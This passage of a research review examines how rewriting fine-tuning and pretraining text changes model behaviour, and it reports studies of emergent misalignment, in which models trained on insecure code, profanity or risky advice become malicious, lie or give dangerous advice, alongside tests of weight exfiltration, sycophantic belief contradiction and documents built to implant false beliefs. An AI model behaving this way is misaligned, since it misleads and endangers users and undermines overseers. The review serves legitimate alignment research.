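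The warm models did worse on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure and is the source of the Disinfo questions. They scored 27%, 22% and 55%, against 42%, 51% and 62% for the models trained on varied tones. The test has only 125 questions, so the individual scores are rough, but the warm version scored lower in all three cases. The warm models seem to have kept their factual knowledge but become more likely to contradict their beliefs. Firm and warm answers to mistaken users also differ in what they assert, so this is evidence about the effect of agreeing with users at least as much as about tone.

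The emoji and compliment models fit this pattern. Emojis, which make a text friendlier without endorsing anything, had no clear effect on accuracy. Compliments, which approve of the user, may have had a small effect. Full warm rewrites had the largest effect, but they also changed far more of the text, so the size of the edits could also explain these differences.

None of these experiments made the comparison suggested earlier, between friendly wording alone and the same wording with validation added. If validation is what makes warm models agree with mistaken users, only the model trained with validation should do so more often than a model trained on neutral rewrites. If both warm models also make more errors than the neutral model on plain questions, friendly wording alone reduces accuracy.

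## Do profanity, style and stated purpose change more than style?

The warmth experiments don't show how much of the damage comes from tone and how much from the claims warm answers make. Research on emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behavior from a narrow training set to unrelated questions, offers some cleaner comparisons. Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code without warning users. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

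*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts surveyed in advance failed to predict this result. Its explanation is that behaving badly everywhere is a more stable and efficient solution for a model to learn than behaving badly in only one area.

In most of these experiments, the trained model answers eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and a judge model scores the answers. Domingues and colleagues count a result as emergent misalignment only if the bad behavior appears on questions outside the training subject, differs from the training content, and reflects more than a loss of ability. By this definition, a model trained on profanity doesn't count as emergently misaligned just because it swears when someone asks about gender roles.

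### The same code with a different request

Betley and colleagues also tested whether the insecure code alone caused broad misalignment. They kept the code and changed only the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a course on secure programming. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code.

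Changing only the requests means there are no rewritten answers to check for content drift. In this kind of fine-tuning, a model usually learns to produce only the answers and uses the requests as context, so it is trained to write exactly the same code in both arms.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with GPT-4.1, using code that Claude wrote and three training seeds per arm. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to the eight questions.

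| Training requests | Ordinary questions | Questions with a classroom note |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, first experiment | 57.7% | 64.1% |
| Educational, first experiment | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Plain, second experiment | 35.8% | 43.9% |
| Educational, second experiment | 0.6% | 7.3% |

On ordinary questions, changing the request lowered the rate by 57.5 points in the first experiment and 35.2 in the second. The experiments used different selections of code from the same source, about 4,500 tasks in one and 5,900 in the other. The direction of the effect is therefore much more certain than its size.

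The last column shows that training on the educational version did have some effect. Dubiński and colleagues added a note to each test question saying that the user was preparing class materials and that the answer would not intentionally contain errors. With this note, the GPT-4.1 models trained on educational requests gave misaligned answers 7% to 8% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. GPT-4.1's misaligned answers were concentrated in a few questions, and in the first experiment 30.4% of its answers about gender roles were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note, so the note alone doesn't explain the increase. Testing GPT-4.1 only on ordinary questions would have suggested that training on insecure code does no harm when the request is educational.

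The educational requests differ from the plain ones by asking openly for insecure code and by giving a good reason for it. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that the good reason isn't essential. Tan and colleagues left the requests and the insecure code unchanged and added a system prompt to every training example. One prompt was "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which gives no legitimate reason for the code. When tested without the prompt, the model was still far less misaligned than one trained without it.

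A prompt saying that the model's code often has a subtle error also worked. A similarly worded placebo saying only that users often ask for code did not, so the extra text alone can't be the reason. The effect seems to depend on whether something in the context accounts for the bad code. If the request or the system prompt already calls for it, the model can learn to write it with less change to its behavior elsewhere.

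### A model trained to swear

Profanity is a harder trait to isolate because it has to appear in the answers. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes a 2025 experiment that used the filtered rewrites discussed earlier. The source texts were a model's answers to requests like "tell me about" followed by a random Wikipedia title. The author trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,000 profane rewrites and another on the plain answers, then asked both models the questions from the insecure-code research.

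The first problem was that the judge model marked down harmless answers for profanity. When a user said they were bored, the profane model enthusiastically described the seed vault in Svalbard, with a lot of swearing, and the judge gave the answer 10 out of 100 for alignment. The author switched to another judge model and instructed it not to count profanity or an informal tone as misalignment if the message is helpful and harmless. This reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The new judge still gave 0 to an answer that crudely asked a bored user what was boring them and offered to help.

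The author therefore read the 75 answers that the judge had rated worst, and family members checked 10 of these decisions.

| Author's verdict | Answers out of 75 |
|---|---|
| Clearly malicious | 10 |
| Selfish but not malicious | 2 |
| Neither | 63 |

By the author's standard, the judge was wrong about most of the answers it rated worst. Only 10 of the 75 were malicious, and because the 75 were the worst of a larger set, the misalignment rate in the whole set was presumably much lower than 13%. The author found no malicious answers from the model trained on plain text, which suggests that the profane training caused some harm beyond bad language.

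The profane model's harmful answers differed from those of models trained on insecure code. When asked for one wish, it once responded with a demand for help tracking down a woman who had left, and described her in degrading terms. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it often proposed far-left policies such as a global minimum wage, which the author didn't count as malicious. The author thought all the answers fit the type of person who swears a lot, whereas models trained on insecure code seem cartoonishly evil. Domingues and colleagues similarly point out that two models can have the same misalignment rate on the eight questions and still misbehave in different ways.

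The author sees the result as support for the persona hypothesis, proposed by OpenAI, that fine-tuning on a narrow habit leads a model to adopt the character of someone who would have it. In line with this, the author observes that released models rarely swear unless asked directly, and that when they do, they show some misalignment without any fine-tuning. The link between swearing and bad behavior may therefore exist before fine-tuning, perhaps because people who swear in ordinary text are also ruder or more aggressive on average.

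However, the two arms differ in more than profanity. The plain arm used all the source answers, including those whose profane versions had failed the filter, so it had more examples and somewhat different topics. The author now thinks the plain arm should have used only the answers whose profane versions passed, but doubts that this matters in practice. That doubt seems reasonable for the malicious answers, since extra encyclopedia text is unlikely to prevent malice.

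A more serious difference is who wrote the text. The source answers used in the plain arm apparently came from the Llama model itself, while another AI wrote the profane versions. Training a model on another model's text can change its behavior even without profanity. The profane model was also less coherent, which could have made some of its answers seem worse. Training on neutral rewrites by the AI that wrote the profane versions would have shown how much of the change in behavior came from the change of writer.

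Neither the judge nor the author could assess the answers blind, because the swearing revealed which model had written them. Another model could rewrite every answer, including the plain model's, to remove any swearing before anyone rates it. The rewriting might also soften the malicious answers, so someone would have to check a sample against the originals.

A judge can make this kind of mistake even when no profanity is involved. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that a small Qwen model counted as emergently misaligned under the usual method after fine-tuning on several harmless datasets. This result led the researchers to examine the model's answers by hand.

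### Risky advice in German, verse and capitals

Swearing may suggest a bad character in a way that writing in German doesn't. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (September 2026), O'Brien, Young and colleagues combined harmful content with several styles that lack this association. They started with 18,447 conversations in which an assistant gives dangerous advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. They then rewrote only the answers to make four more versions, one each in German, Shakespearean English, verse and capital letters.

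The researchers measured style and harm separately. They used a language detector to identify German, a simple program to check for capitals, and judge models to identify verse and Shakespearean English. To measure harm, they asked the model 280 new advice questions and ran six tests of broader misbehavior, including one that gave the model a chance to copy its weights out of the system.

They wanted a 120-billion-parameter model to learn the style without learning to cause harm. Before fine-tuning it on the bad advice, they trained it on documents about a special "quarantine" context in which AI systems are allowed to misbehave. During fine-tuning, they used a system prompt that placed the model in this context, then tested the model without that prompt.

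| Average over the five versions of the advice | Risky advice | Broader misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| Same system prompt, no quarantine documents | 49% | 41% |
| Quarantine documents about unsafe behavior | 21% | 17% |

The documents cut both kinds of harm by more than half, but all four styles still appeared in answers to other questions, some more often than others. A model can therefore learn the style of its training answers without learning their harmful behavior to the same degree, even when every example contains both.

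Part of the reduction didn't depend on what the documents said about safety. Three harmless sets, including one in which the special context made the model relate every question to baking, lowered the two rates by 9 and 13 points on average. The separation was also fragile because, as with the classroom note, a cue that resembled the training context brought the behavior back. When O'Brien and colleagues told the model that it was "in quarantine mode", using the ordinary word instead of the special token from training, the rates rose from 21% to 51% and from 17% to 37%. The same words had no effect before the model was fine-tuned on risky advice.

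These averages don't show whether the style itself changed the amount of harm. Bad advice in verse might be less persuasive to a reader and still teach the model just as much misbehavior, or the unusual form might weaken the lesson. Answering that requires a separate misalignment rate for each style, and preferably a judge that grades German and verse as strictly as English prose. It also requires good advice in the same styles:

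| | Ordinary English | Shakespearean English |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice | A | B |
| Risky advice | C | D |

If the letters stand for misalignment rates, B − A is the effect of the style alone, and (D − C) − (B − A) is how much the style adds to or subtracts from the effect of bad advice. Comparing only D with C would mix these two effects.

### Changing one kind of formatting can change others

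Even a purely visual trait can be hard to change in isolation. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of answers with one marked as better, a procedure called preference training. The model picked up bold type, em dashes, emojis, horizontal rules and tables. They then repeated the training while trying to prevent it from learning one of these five traits, and used a text search to count all five in its answers. Most methods reduced the others as well.

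The study did not rewrite its corpus, and some of the spillover came from the methods it used instead. One method used a simple classifier to find tokens associated with bold type and ignored those tokens during training. Bhalla and colleagues think the classifier detected heavy styling in general, so the method also removed evidence of tables and emojis. A fixed rule that deletes only the asterisks around bold words wouldn't have this problem.

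Methods based on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many narrow features, affected the other formatting less. They also reduced the targeted formatting less, perhaps because a model has several features for bold type and the methods covered only some of them.

Spillover could also happen inside the model. If the model represents all five kinds of formatting as parts of one elaborate style, training it on text with less bold type could make it use fewer tables, even if the number of tables in the training text stayed the same. A more precise rewrite wouldn't prevent this, because the drop in tables would be a real effect of the trait. Researchers can distinguish this from spillover in the rewriting by counting every kind of formatting in both the training text and the trained model's answers. If tables become rarer only in the answers, the spillover happened inside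 the model.

Tan and colleagues found a similar link between language and capitals. They trained models on answers to school mathematics problems, rewritten in Spanish and capital letters, with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish." When tested without the prompt, GPT-4.1 answered in English and often used capitals, so it had mainly learned the capitals. But the prompt also made it learn capitals less well. A small Qwen model didn't show this side effect, so the link may depend on the model.

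A model can pick up a style from a small share of its training data. In another experiment, Bhalla and colleagues rewrote 5% of the fine-tuning answers to bring up goblins and added preference pairs that favored goblins for 5% of the prompts. The model then mentioned goblins in half of its answers on a standard set of tests. A habit that a rewriter accidentally introduces into one answer in 20 could therefore show up in the trained model, at least if it is as distinctive as mentioning goblins.

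### Does any surprising text have this effect?

Insecure code and swearing are both things that a well-behaved assistant rarely writes. If any sufficiently unlikely text disrupted a model's behavior, the particular trait would matter much less than it seems to. The usual measure of how unlikely a text is for a model is its average loss before training:

surprise = −(1/n) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token n)]

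Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token, given the request and the earlier tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A surprise of 3 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% per token, and 6 nats to about 0.25%.

Training on harmless but unusual answers can cause misalignment. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff trained models on unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. These models became misaligned, but models trained on popular tastes did not. Woodruff varied the data and concluded that the unpopularity of the tastes was the cause. But an unpopular taste is also an unlikely answer, so the result fits the surprise explanation too.

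*Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on 200 correct, harmless answers about excrement. In one example, the user asks what one might find on a pavement and the assistant replies "Dog poo". The trained model occasionally gave harmful answers to the standard questions. For example, it said it wanted to hack into government systems, and it suggested mixing household cleaning products, which can release toxic gas.

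Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, replied that fine-tuning on harmless data can produce misaligned answers to these questions 1% to 2% of the time. The post's author then trained a control on ordinary answers to the same questions, and it gave fewer harmful answers. But the control text was also much less surprising, so training changed that model less. *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, by a reader of the post, describes a third version. It kept the subject but rewrote the answers in the language of non-dualism, the idea that observer and observed are one. For example, it treats excrement on the pavement and the person walking there as appearances of the same awareness.

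| Training answers | Surprise before training | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | About 3 nats | Fewer than the excrement version |
| About excrement | About 6 nats | Rare, but the most of the three |
| About excrement, in non-dual language | About 7 nats | Fewer than the excrement version |

The non-dual answers did less damage, when they should have done the most if surprise were the whole explanation. This is only weak evidence against surprise being the whole explanation, because the experiment was small, another reader pointed out that average harmfulness scores hardly rose even for the original version, and the non-dual rewrite changed far more than style. Many of its answers no longer address the question, so the model might have learned to be mystical instead of crude.

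Dubiński and colleagues ran a better test by varying surprise while keeping the type of content the same. Five models wrote deliberately wrong answers to 5,062 trivia questions. The researchers ranked the five answers to each question by how much they surprised the model to be trained, and made one training set from each rank. If surprise caused misalignment, misalignment should have risen from the least surprising set to the most surprising. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it stayed between 17.9% and 24.9% and fell slightly as surprise increased. For a Qwen model, it varied between 5.8% and 17.3% without a steady rise, though with that much variation a modest effect could go unnoticed.

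Surprise did matter when a system prompt during training explained the wrong answers as a kind of game. DeepSeek's misalignment rose from 0.2% with the least surprising answers to 8.7% with the fourth set, and Qwen's rose from 2.7% to 15.8%. These tests used the same system prompt as the training. The explanation apparently limited misalignment most when the wrong answers were close to what the model would have written itself.

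The experiments on insecure code also suggest that the effect is larger when the training data is more surprising to the model. With plain requests, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 57.7% of the time after training on Claude's insecure code and 28.7% after training on its own. In the second experiment the difference was smaller, at 35.8% against 26.2%. The two models had written different code, so Claude's may also have contained worse flaws. GPT-4.1's own code, which should have been fairly predictable to it, still caused a great deal of misalignment.

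Tan and colleagues propose a narrower role for surprise, in which a prompt that calls for a behavior makes that behavior less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. This explanation fits both the educational requests and the evil-assistant prompt. It doesn't explain why one surprising text makes a model malicious and another makes it merely odd. That difference probably depends on what the model already associates with each text.

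In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona hypothesis, arguing that emergent misalignment differs fundamentally from a change of persona. They found that test questions drew more evil answers the closer they were to the training data in the untrained model's internal representation. The correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Distance therefore predicts which questions will bring out bad behavior in a trained model, which fits the results with the classroom note. It is less helpful in explaining why excrement should do more harm than ordinary answers to the same questions.

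*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) raises another possibility, that fine-tuning on unfamiliar data makes a model forget some of its earlier safety training. Fine-tuning on secure code or popular tastes didn't cause misalignment, which suggests that fine-tuning alone isn't enough to do this. But both kinds of data are probably easy for a model to predict, so training on them may have changed the model too little to be a fair test.

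A fairer control would be as surprising as the harmful text without suggesting anything bad about its author. Good advice written in Shakespearean English or capital letters could work if researchers chose examples as surprising as the risky advice and trained both models until their loss had fallen by the same amount. If the model trained on good advice stayed harmless, neither surprise nor forgetting would be enough to explain the damage to the other model.

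## What happens when pretraining or reasoning text is rewritten?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers fine-tuned a model that had already learned from a vast amount of other text, which may have caused some of the behavior they measured. Pretraining a new model only on rewritten text avoids this problem. But pretraining is expensive, so these experiments mostly use small models, often with a single training run for each version of the text.

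### Simplified web pages

Velasco and Roque trained two models at each of six sizes, from 28 million to 500 million parameters. They trained one on about two billion tokens of educational web pages and the other on the same pages after Llama 3.1 8B had simplified them. Each training run made one pass through its corpus.

They then fine-tuned every model on seven language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Average scores ranged from about 67 for the smallest models to 71 for the largest, and the two versions never differed by more than 0.8 points. Models without pretraining scored 61 to 62.5, so pretraining clearly helped, and by about the same amount with either text.

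Two of the seven tasks add little information, because pretraining barely raised the scores on one and usually lowered them on the other. Velasco and Roque suspect that training on separate paragraphs left the models poor at working out who or what a word refers to. On the remaining five, the largest gap between the two versions is about 1.1 points, in favor of simplified text.

Fine-tuning can hide differences between models, since it trains them all on the same data. Velasco and Roque therefore also ran zero-shot tests, which involve no further training. The model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the most probable one counts as its choice. The table shows scores averaged over the six model sizes.

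| Test | Subject | Original text | Simplified text | Sizes at which simplified text did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Grammar | 70.7% | 70.8% | 3 of 6 |
| BLiMP supplement | Grammar in dialogue and questions | 60.4% | 62.0% | 6 of 6 |
| EWoK | Basic knowledge of the world | 54.4% | 53.9% | 1 of 6 |
| Entity tracking | Following the things a text mentions | 24.5% | 20.7% | 2 of 6 |
| ARC-Easy | School science | 38.7% | 35.9% | 1 of 6 |
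| PIQA | Everyday physical common sense | 58.4% | 58.9% | 4 of 6 |

Two further tests of common sense and science showed no clear difference. Velasco and Roque conclude that simpler text helps with linguistic knowledge and more complex text with world knowledge and entity tracking. The advantage in grammar comes entirely from the supplement, since the models tied on the main grammar test. Guessing would score 20% on entity tracking, so the models trained on simplified text had learned almost nothing about the task.

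### Is the knowledge gap real?

All pretraining used one seed, so each zero-shot score apparently comes from a single run. The fine-tuning scores used three seeds, but these varied only the fine-tuning.

Small changes in training can move these scores by more than the gaps in the table. In a later experiment, the same researchers trained a 256-million-parameter model of the same design on the same original pages, but with two passes over them and a lower learning rate. It scored 37.8% on ARC-Easy instead of 42.1%. That 4.3-point difference has nothing to do with simplicity, yet it exceeds the average gap of 2.9 points between original and simplified text. Entity tracking scores are just as erratic. With original text, they fell from 29.7% to 20.8% between the 256-million and 500-million-parameter models, although larger models usually do better.

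The most consistent result, the supplement's six out of six, could also be luck. If the text made no difference and the six comparisons were independent, the same version would score higher on a given test at all six sizes about 3% of the time. With eight tests, the chance of at least one such result is about 22%. The gaps in world knowledge and school science each appear at five of the six sizes, so they are plausible but far from certain.

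If the knowledge gap is real, missing content could explain it, since the simplified corpus is about 15% shorter and has lost some detail. The number of distinct words also fell by almost half, from 5.23 million to 2.76 million.

One sample simplification in Velasco and Roque's instruction shows how this could affect a science test. It changes the description of the mitochondrion from an "organelle found in most eukaryotic organisms" to "a part of most cells". A model trained on such text might learn the fact and still fail a question that uses the word "eukaryotic". Losing a technical term is arguably part of simplifying a text, whereas losing a fact is content drift. To tell these apart, a researcher could sort the test questions by whether the facts and terms they require remain in the simplified corpus. The researcher could also delete the lost details from the original pages and train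 a third model on the result. A neutral rewrite by the same Llama model would help too.

Simplified text is also more repetitive, which may matter more than how easy it is to read. In *Readability ≠ Learnability*, Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025) had a Llama model write a billion tokens of stories in the vocabulary of a three- or four-year-old and another billion for college-educated readers. Models with 33 million parameters or fewer learned to write coherent stories about as well from the harder set as from the easier one, and they report that coherence developed even faster with the harder text. Small models trained on ordinary web pages struggled. The variety of short word sequences in a corpus predicted success better than its readability did. The stories were new rather than rewritten, so their content differed too, but the result suggests that simplifying a corpus changes at least its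 repetitiveness as well as its readability.

That complicates another of Velasco and Roque's findings. As models got smaller, their perplexity (how poorly they predicted text) rose faster with the original pages than with the simplified ones, which Velasco and Roque take as a sign that small models cope better with simple text. But they measured the rise by subtraction, so the same percentage increase looks smaller when perplexity starts lower. Increases from 10 to 15 and from 20 to 30 are both 50%, but the second is twice as large in points. More repetitive text usually has lower perplexity, so part of the simplified text's apparent advantage could come from the choice of measure.

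### Simple text first, last or mixed in

The later experiment, in *Beyond Repetition* (Roque and Velasco, 2025), tested whether adding simplified text to the original is useful. All models trained on the same number of paragraphs. One group trained on the original text twice, and the others trained on the original and simplified versions once each, in different orders. The fine-tuning column gives the average over five tasks.

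| Training text | 124M: fine-tuning | 124M: entity tracking | 256M: fine-tuning | 256M: entity tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original twice | 70.9 | 22.4% | 73.9 | 30.1% |
| Both versions mixed | 71.1 | 28.1% | 75.7 | 35.0% |
| Simplified, then original | 71.4 | 31.7% | 75.3 | 30.8% |
| Original, then simplified | 71.1 | 36.9% | 75.5 | 34.1% |

Adding the simplified version did at least as well as repeating the original in every column, even though those models saw about 7% fewer tokens. After fine-tuning, the smaller model did best when it had started with simple text, and the larger one did best when the two versions had been mixed. Roque and Velasco suggest that small models benefit from a simple-to-complex order, but in the smaller model that order beat mixing by only 0.3 points, and each schedule again had a single pretraining seed.

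The entity-tracking scores are hard to reconcile with the first study, where simplified text seemed to make models worse at this task. In this study, the smaller model scored 14.5 points higher when its second pass used simplified text than when it repeated the original. The larger model gained only 4 points, though it should have shown a similar gain if simple text helps only after a model has learned from complex text. Entity-tracking scores at this scale may be too unstable to show whether simplified text helps or hurts.

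The experiment also does not show that simplicity caused the improvement. A second version of a paragraph gives the model new wording for the same content, and an equally difficult paraphrase might have helped just as much. Using neutral rewrites for the second pass would test this.

### Changing who a text is about

In 2022, Qian and colleagues deliberately changed the content of RoBERTa's training text with their perturber, the rewriting model described earlier. RoBERTa is a widely used language model from 2019. In each stretch of 256 tokens, they picked one word that referred to a person's gender, race or age, and the perturber rewrote the text so that the person belonged to another group, chosen at random. If most of the nurses in a corpus are women, for example, random changes weaken the link between nursing and women, so a model has less of a stereotype to learn.

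They named the resulting model FairBERTa and trained it at two scales. The table compares it with RoBERTa on three measures of bias. HolisticBias measures how often the model treats similar sentences differently when they are about different groups, and WEAT/SEAT counts statistically significant associations between groups and other concepts. Lower is better for both. CrowS-Pairs gives the share of sentence pairs in which the model prefers the more stereotyped version, so 50% is ideal.

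| Measure | 16 GB: RoBERTa | 16 GB: FairBERTa | 160 GB: RoBERTa | 160 GB: FairBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias, gender | 36.1% | 19.9% | 40.6% | 35.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 52.3% | 51.9% | 55.0% | 51.5% |
| HolisticBias, race | 27.3% | 23.8% | 28.4% | 27.6% |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 55.0% | 55.0% | 53.9% | 57.6% |
| HolisticBias, age | 42.9% | 38.9% | 36.4% | 41.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs, age | 50.6% | 63.2% | 66.7% | 63.2% |
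| WEAT/SEAT, all groups | 53.5% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 36.7% |

Bias fell in 10 of the 14 comparisons, rose in three and stayed the same in one. Gender bias fell on every measure, while the results for race and age depend on the measure. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that bias measures often disagree and that CrowS-Pairs contains noisy data. The 16 GB comparison is better matched because they trained both models themselves, whereas the larger RoBERTa was the version its developers had released.

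Average accuracy on six language tasks was nearly the same, at 83.3% for both smaller models and 84.3% and 84.7% for the two larger ones. Those tasks would not show whether FairBERTa had learned false history from passages like the one about King Victor.

Four years later, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, repeated the experiment on a corpus of about 100 million words, using the same perturber and roughly 1/800 of the computing time. The perturber changed 84.9% of the passages, nearly always by changing someone's gender. Bias fell and general performance rose slightly, as in the original study. Trhlik and colleagues suspect that performance improved because the perturber tidied the word order of badly written sentences. If so, the gain is a side effect of rewriting, and it should also appear when the perturber rewrites each passage without changing anyone's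 group.

They did include a placebo in a related experiment. For every sentence with a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender reversed, which enlarged the corpus by about 59%. For the placebo, they trained another model on the original corpus plus the same number of randomly chosen duplicates. Both models did somewhat worse on language tests, but only the gender-reversed copies substantially reduced bias. The loss of performance therefore came from the extra text, while most of the drop in bias came from balancing the genders. Four training seeds gave similar results.

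#### Removing toxic language

Trhlik and colleagues also compared rewriting with deletion. About 3.4% of the sentences in their corpus were toxic or hateful. When a large Llama model rewrote these sentences politely, bias fell surprisingly little. Deleting them reduced bias much more, while deleting the same number of harmless sentences did not.

One explanation they offer is that the Llama model brought its own style and biases into the corpus. Another possible explanation is that the rewriter was told to remove the toxicity without changing the meaning. A polite sentence can express the same stereotype as a rude one, so a faithful rewrite would remove the insulting tone and keep the prejudice, whereas deletion removes both. If so, the measured bias comes mainly from what toxic sentences assert rather than from their tone. Checking the rewritten sentences for stereotypes would show which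 explanation fits better.

### Text with and without reasoning habits

Rewriting can also change the problem-solving methods shown in a text. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) investigated why some models gain more than others from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens behavior that earns a reward, here mainly for correct answers. They studied four habits: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backward from the goal.

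The test was Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After the same reinforcement learning, a Qwen model with three billion parameters solved about 60% of the puzzles and a Llama model of the same size solved about 30%. Before this training, Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama did.

To find out whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues used a larger Qwen model to sort mathematical web pages into those that showed the habits and those that mostly lacked them. The same model then rewrote both groups as questions, thoughts and answers, producing two corpora of 8.3 million tokens each. They continued Llama's pretraining on one corpus or the other before starting reinforcement learning. Llama trained on the habit-rich corpus improved about as much as Qwen had, while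 Llama trained on the other corpus made only limited gains.

The two corpora matched in format and size, but their content came from different pages. Pages with checking and backtracking might be worked solutions to hard problems, while the others might be lists of definitions. A model could therefore learn more about solving puzzles from the first kind even if the habits themselves had no effect. The rewriting also differed, because only the instruction for the habit-rich corpus said to include the habits. Rewriting each page twice, once with the habits and once without, would match the corpora more closely.

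Even that design couldn't hold content completely fixed. A check such as "8 × 35 is 280, which is too high" is a mathematical claim, so adding checks adds content. The version without habits could explain the same steps at equal length, but it would still lack the failed attempts and corrections that make up backtracking.

A second experiment by Gandhi and colleagues addresses some of these doubts. They instructed Claude 3.5 Sonnet to use particular habits while solving Countdown puzzles, then fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of these solutions before reinforcement learning. Llama then did about as well as Qwen. When they replaced the solutions with meaningless placeholders of the same length, Llama's score stayed at 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone don't help. Solutions that used the habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

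However, the placeholders removed the arithmetic along with the habits, and all the other training sets included backtracking. Training on ordinary step-by-step solutions, with no checking or backtracking, would show whether Llama needed those habits or just written-out mathematics. During reinforcement learning on the set with all four habits, checking and backtracking became more common while the other two faded. A habit's value may therefore depend on the task, and in Countdown it helps to try one combination after another.

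### False claims with a warning attached

Models can learn useful habits from wrong solutions, but they can also learn false beliefs from false documents, even when the documents carry a warning. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training models on synthetic documents written to make them believe something untrue. In one version, each document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe a falsehood. In another, a longer introduction also identified which claims were false.

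When asked, the models easily identified such documents as untrustworthy, but training on the documents still moved the models toward believing the claims. The notices weakened these beliefs only when the claims were egregiously false.

This experiment tests the effect of marking a claim as false in a document that otherwise asserts it. Apart from the notice, a marked document can have the same wording, tone and reading difficulty as an unmarked one, so its style barely changes. But its content differs sharply by the standard described earlier, which requires a rewrite to match its source in certainty.

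This result may occur because training rewards a model for predicting the next word, and the words after the notice are the same in both versions. The model could learn that the claim appears only in documents marked as false, but learning the claim as a fact also helps it predict the text.

Context had a much larger effect in the insecure-code experiments, where a legitimate reason for the request prevented most of the broader misbehavior. This may be because those requests gave the model a reason for its own behavior, whereas a notice describes someone else's document. Consistent with this, another test in *Believe It or Not* suggests that models don't adopt a false belief if they decide during training to pretend it is true.

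Rewriters that turn "may" into "is" also change how strongly a text commits to a claim, though less drastically. If models tend to absorb a claim regardless of the warnings around it, these changes might affect their factual beliefs less than the difference in meaning would suggest. They could still affect how confidently a model speaks, because a hedge, unlike a separate notice, is part of the sentence the model learns to produce. Researchers could test this by comparing a version of the data that expresses doubt at the top of each document with one that expresses the same doubt inside every sentence that makes the claim.

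## What causal claims can these experiments support?

If a model trained on warm rewrites makes more mistakes than one trained on neutral rewrites, it's tempting to conclude that warmth makes language models less accurate. The experiment estimates something much narrower:

estimated effect = E[B(M(R(T, i₁)))] − E[B(M(R(T, i₀)))]

T is the set of source texts and R is the rewriter, which follows instruction i₁ to produce text with the trait and i₀ to produce the comparison version, such as a neutral paraphrase. M is one starting model trained in one way, B is the measured behavior, and E is the average over training seeds and repeated rewrites. Many experiments skip this averaging and train a single model on a single rewrite.

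The formula represents warmth only through an instruction and the way one rewriter followed it. Reber and colleagues point out that asking for a more helpful answer changes different attributes than asking for a more helpful answer with additional information. For Qwen-32B, the main warmth experiment estimates how much two passes of fine-tuning on GPT-4o's warm versions of 3,667 answers change the error rate, compared with no fine-tuning.

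### Four claims of increasing strength

Researchers might draw four conclusions from such an estimate, listed here from weakest to strongest. Each requires the premises of the weaker ones, plus its own.

| Claim | Additional premises |
|---|---|
| Training on this corpus changed the behavior | The difference between arms exceeds chance variation, and the test measures both arms equally well |
| The trait caused the change | Nothing else that differs between the arms, such as length, certainty or added claims, is responsible |
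| The trait would cause it in other models | The effect doesn't depend on the model's size or family, the training method or the rewriter |
| The trait causes it in deployed systems | The effect survives later training and mixing with other data, and it appears in real use |

### Why the training run is the unit of replication

Suppose a researcher trains one warm model and one neutral model and asks each 10,000 questions. The warm model gets 70% right and the neutral one 74%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 1.2 points either way, so these two models almost certainly differ in accuracy. But two models trained on the same text with different seeds also differ, so the gap may not come from warmth. Asking more questions can't settle this, because all the warm model's answers come from a single training run. The researcher would need to train several models of each kind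 with different seeds.

Chance differences between training runs can be large. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same Greek data three times, changing only the random seed. The models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a reasoning test. The standard deviation across the three runs was 4.4 points, while the uncertainty from the choice of 1,000 test questions was about 3.4 points either way. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training method they had seen in single runs, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

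A statistically significant result from one run can also disappear or reverse when training is repeated. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), adding 348 training examples seemed to lower the error rate by one point (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 2.0 points), but the improvement disappeared with new seeds. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports three runs of the same reinforcement learning procedure with effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, each statistically significant on its own.

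For a trait study with three runs per arm and a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds, the uncertainty is:

standard error of the difference = √(2²/3 + 2²/3) ≈ 1.6 points

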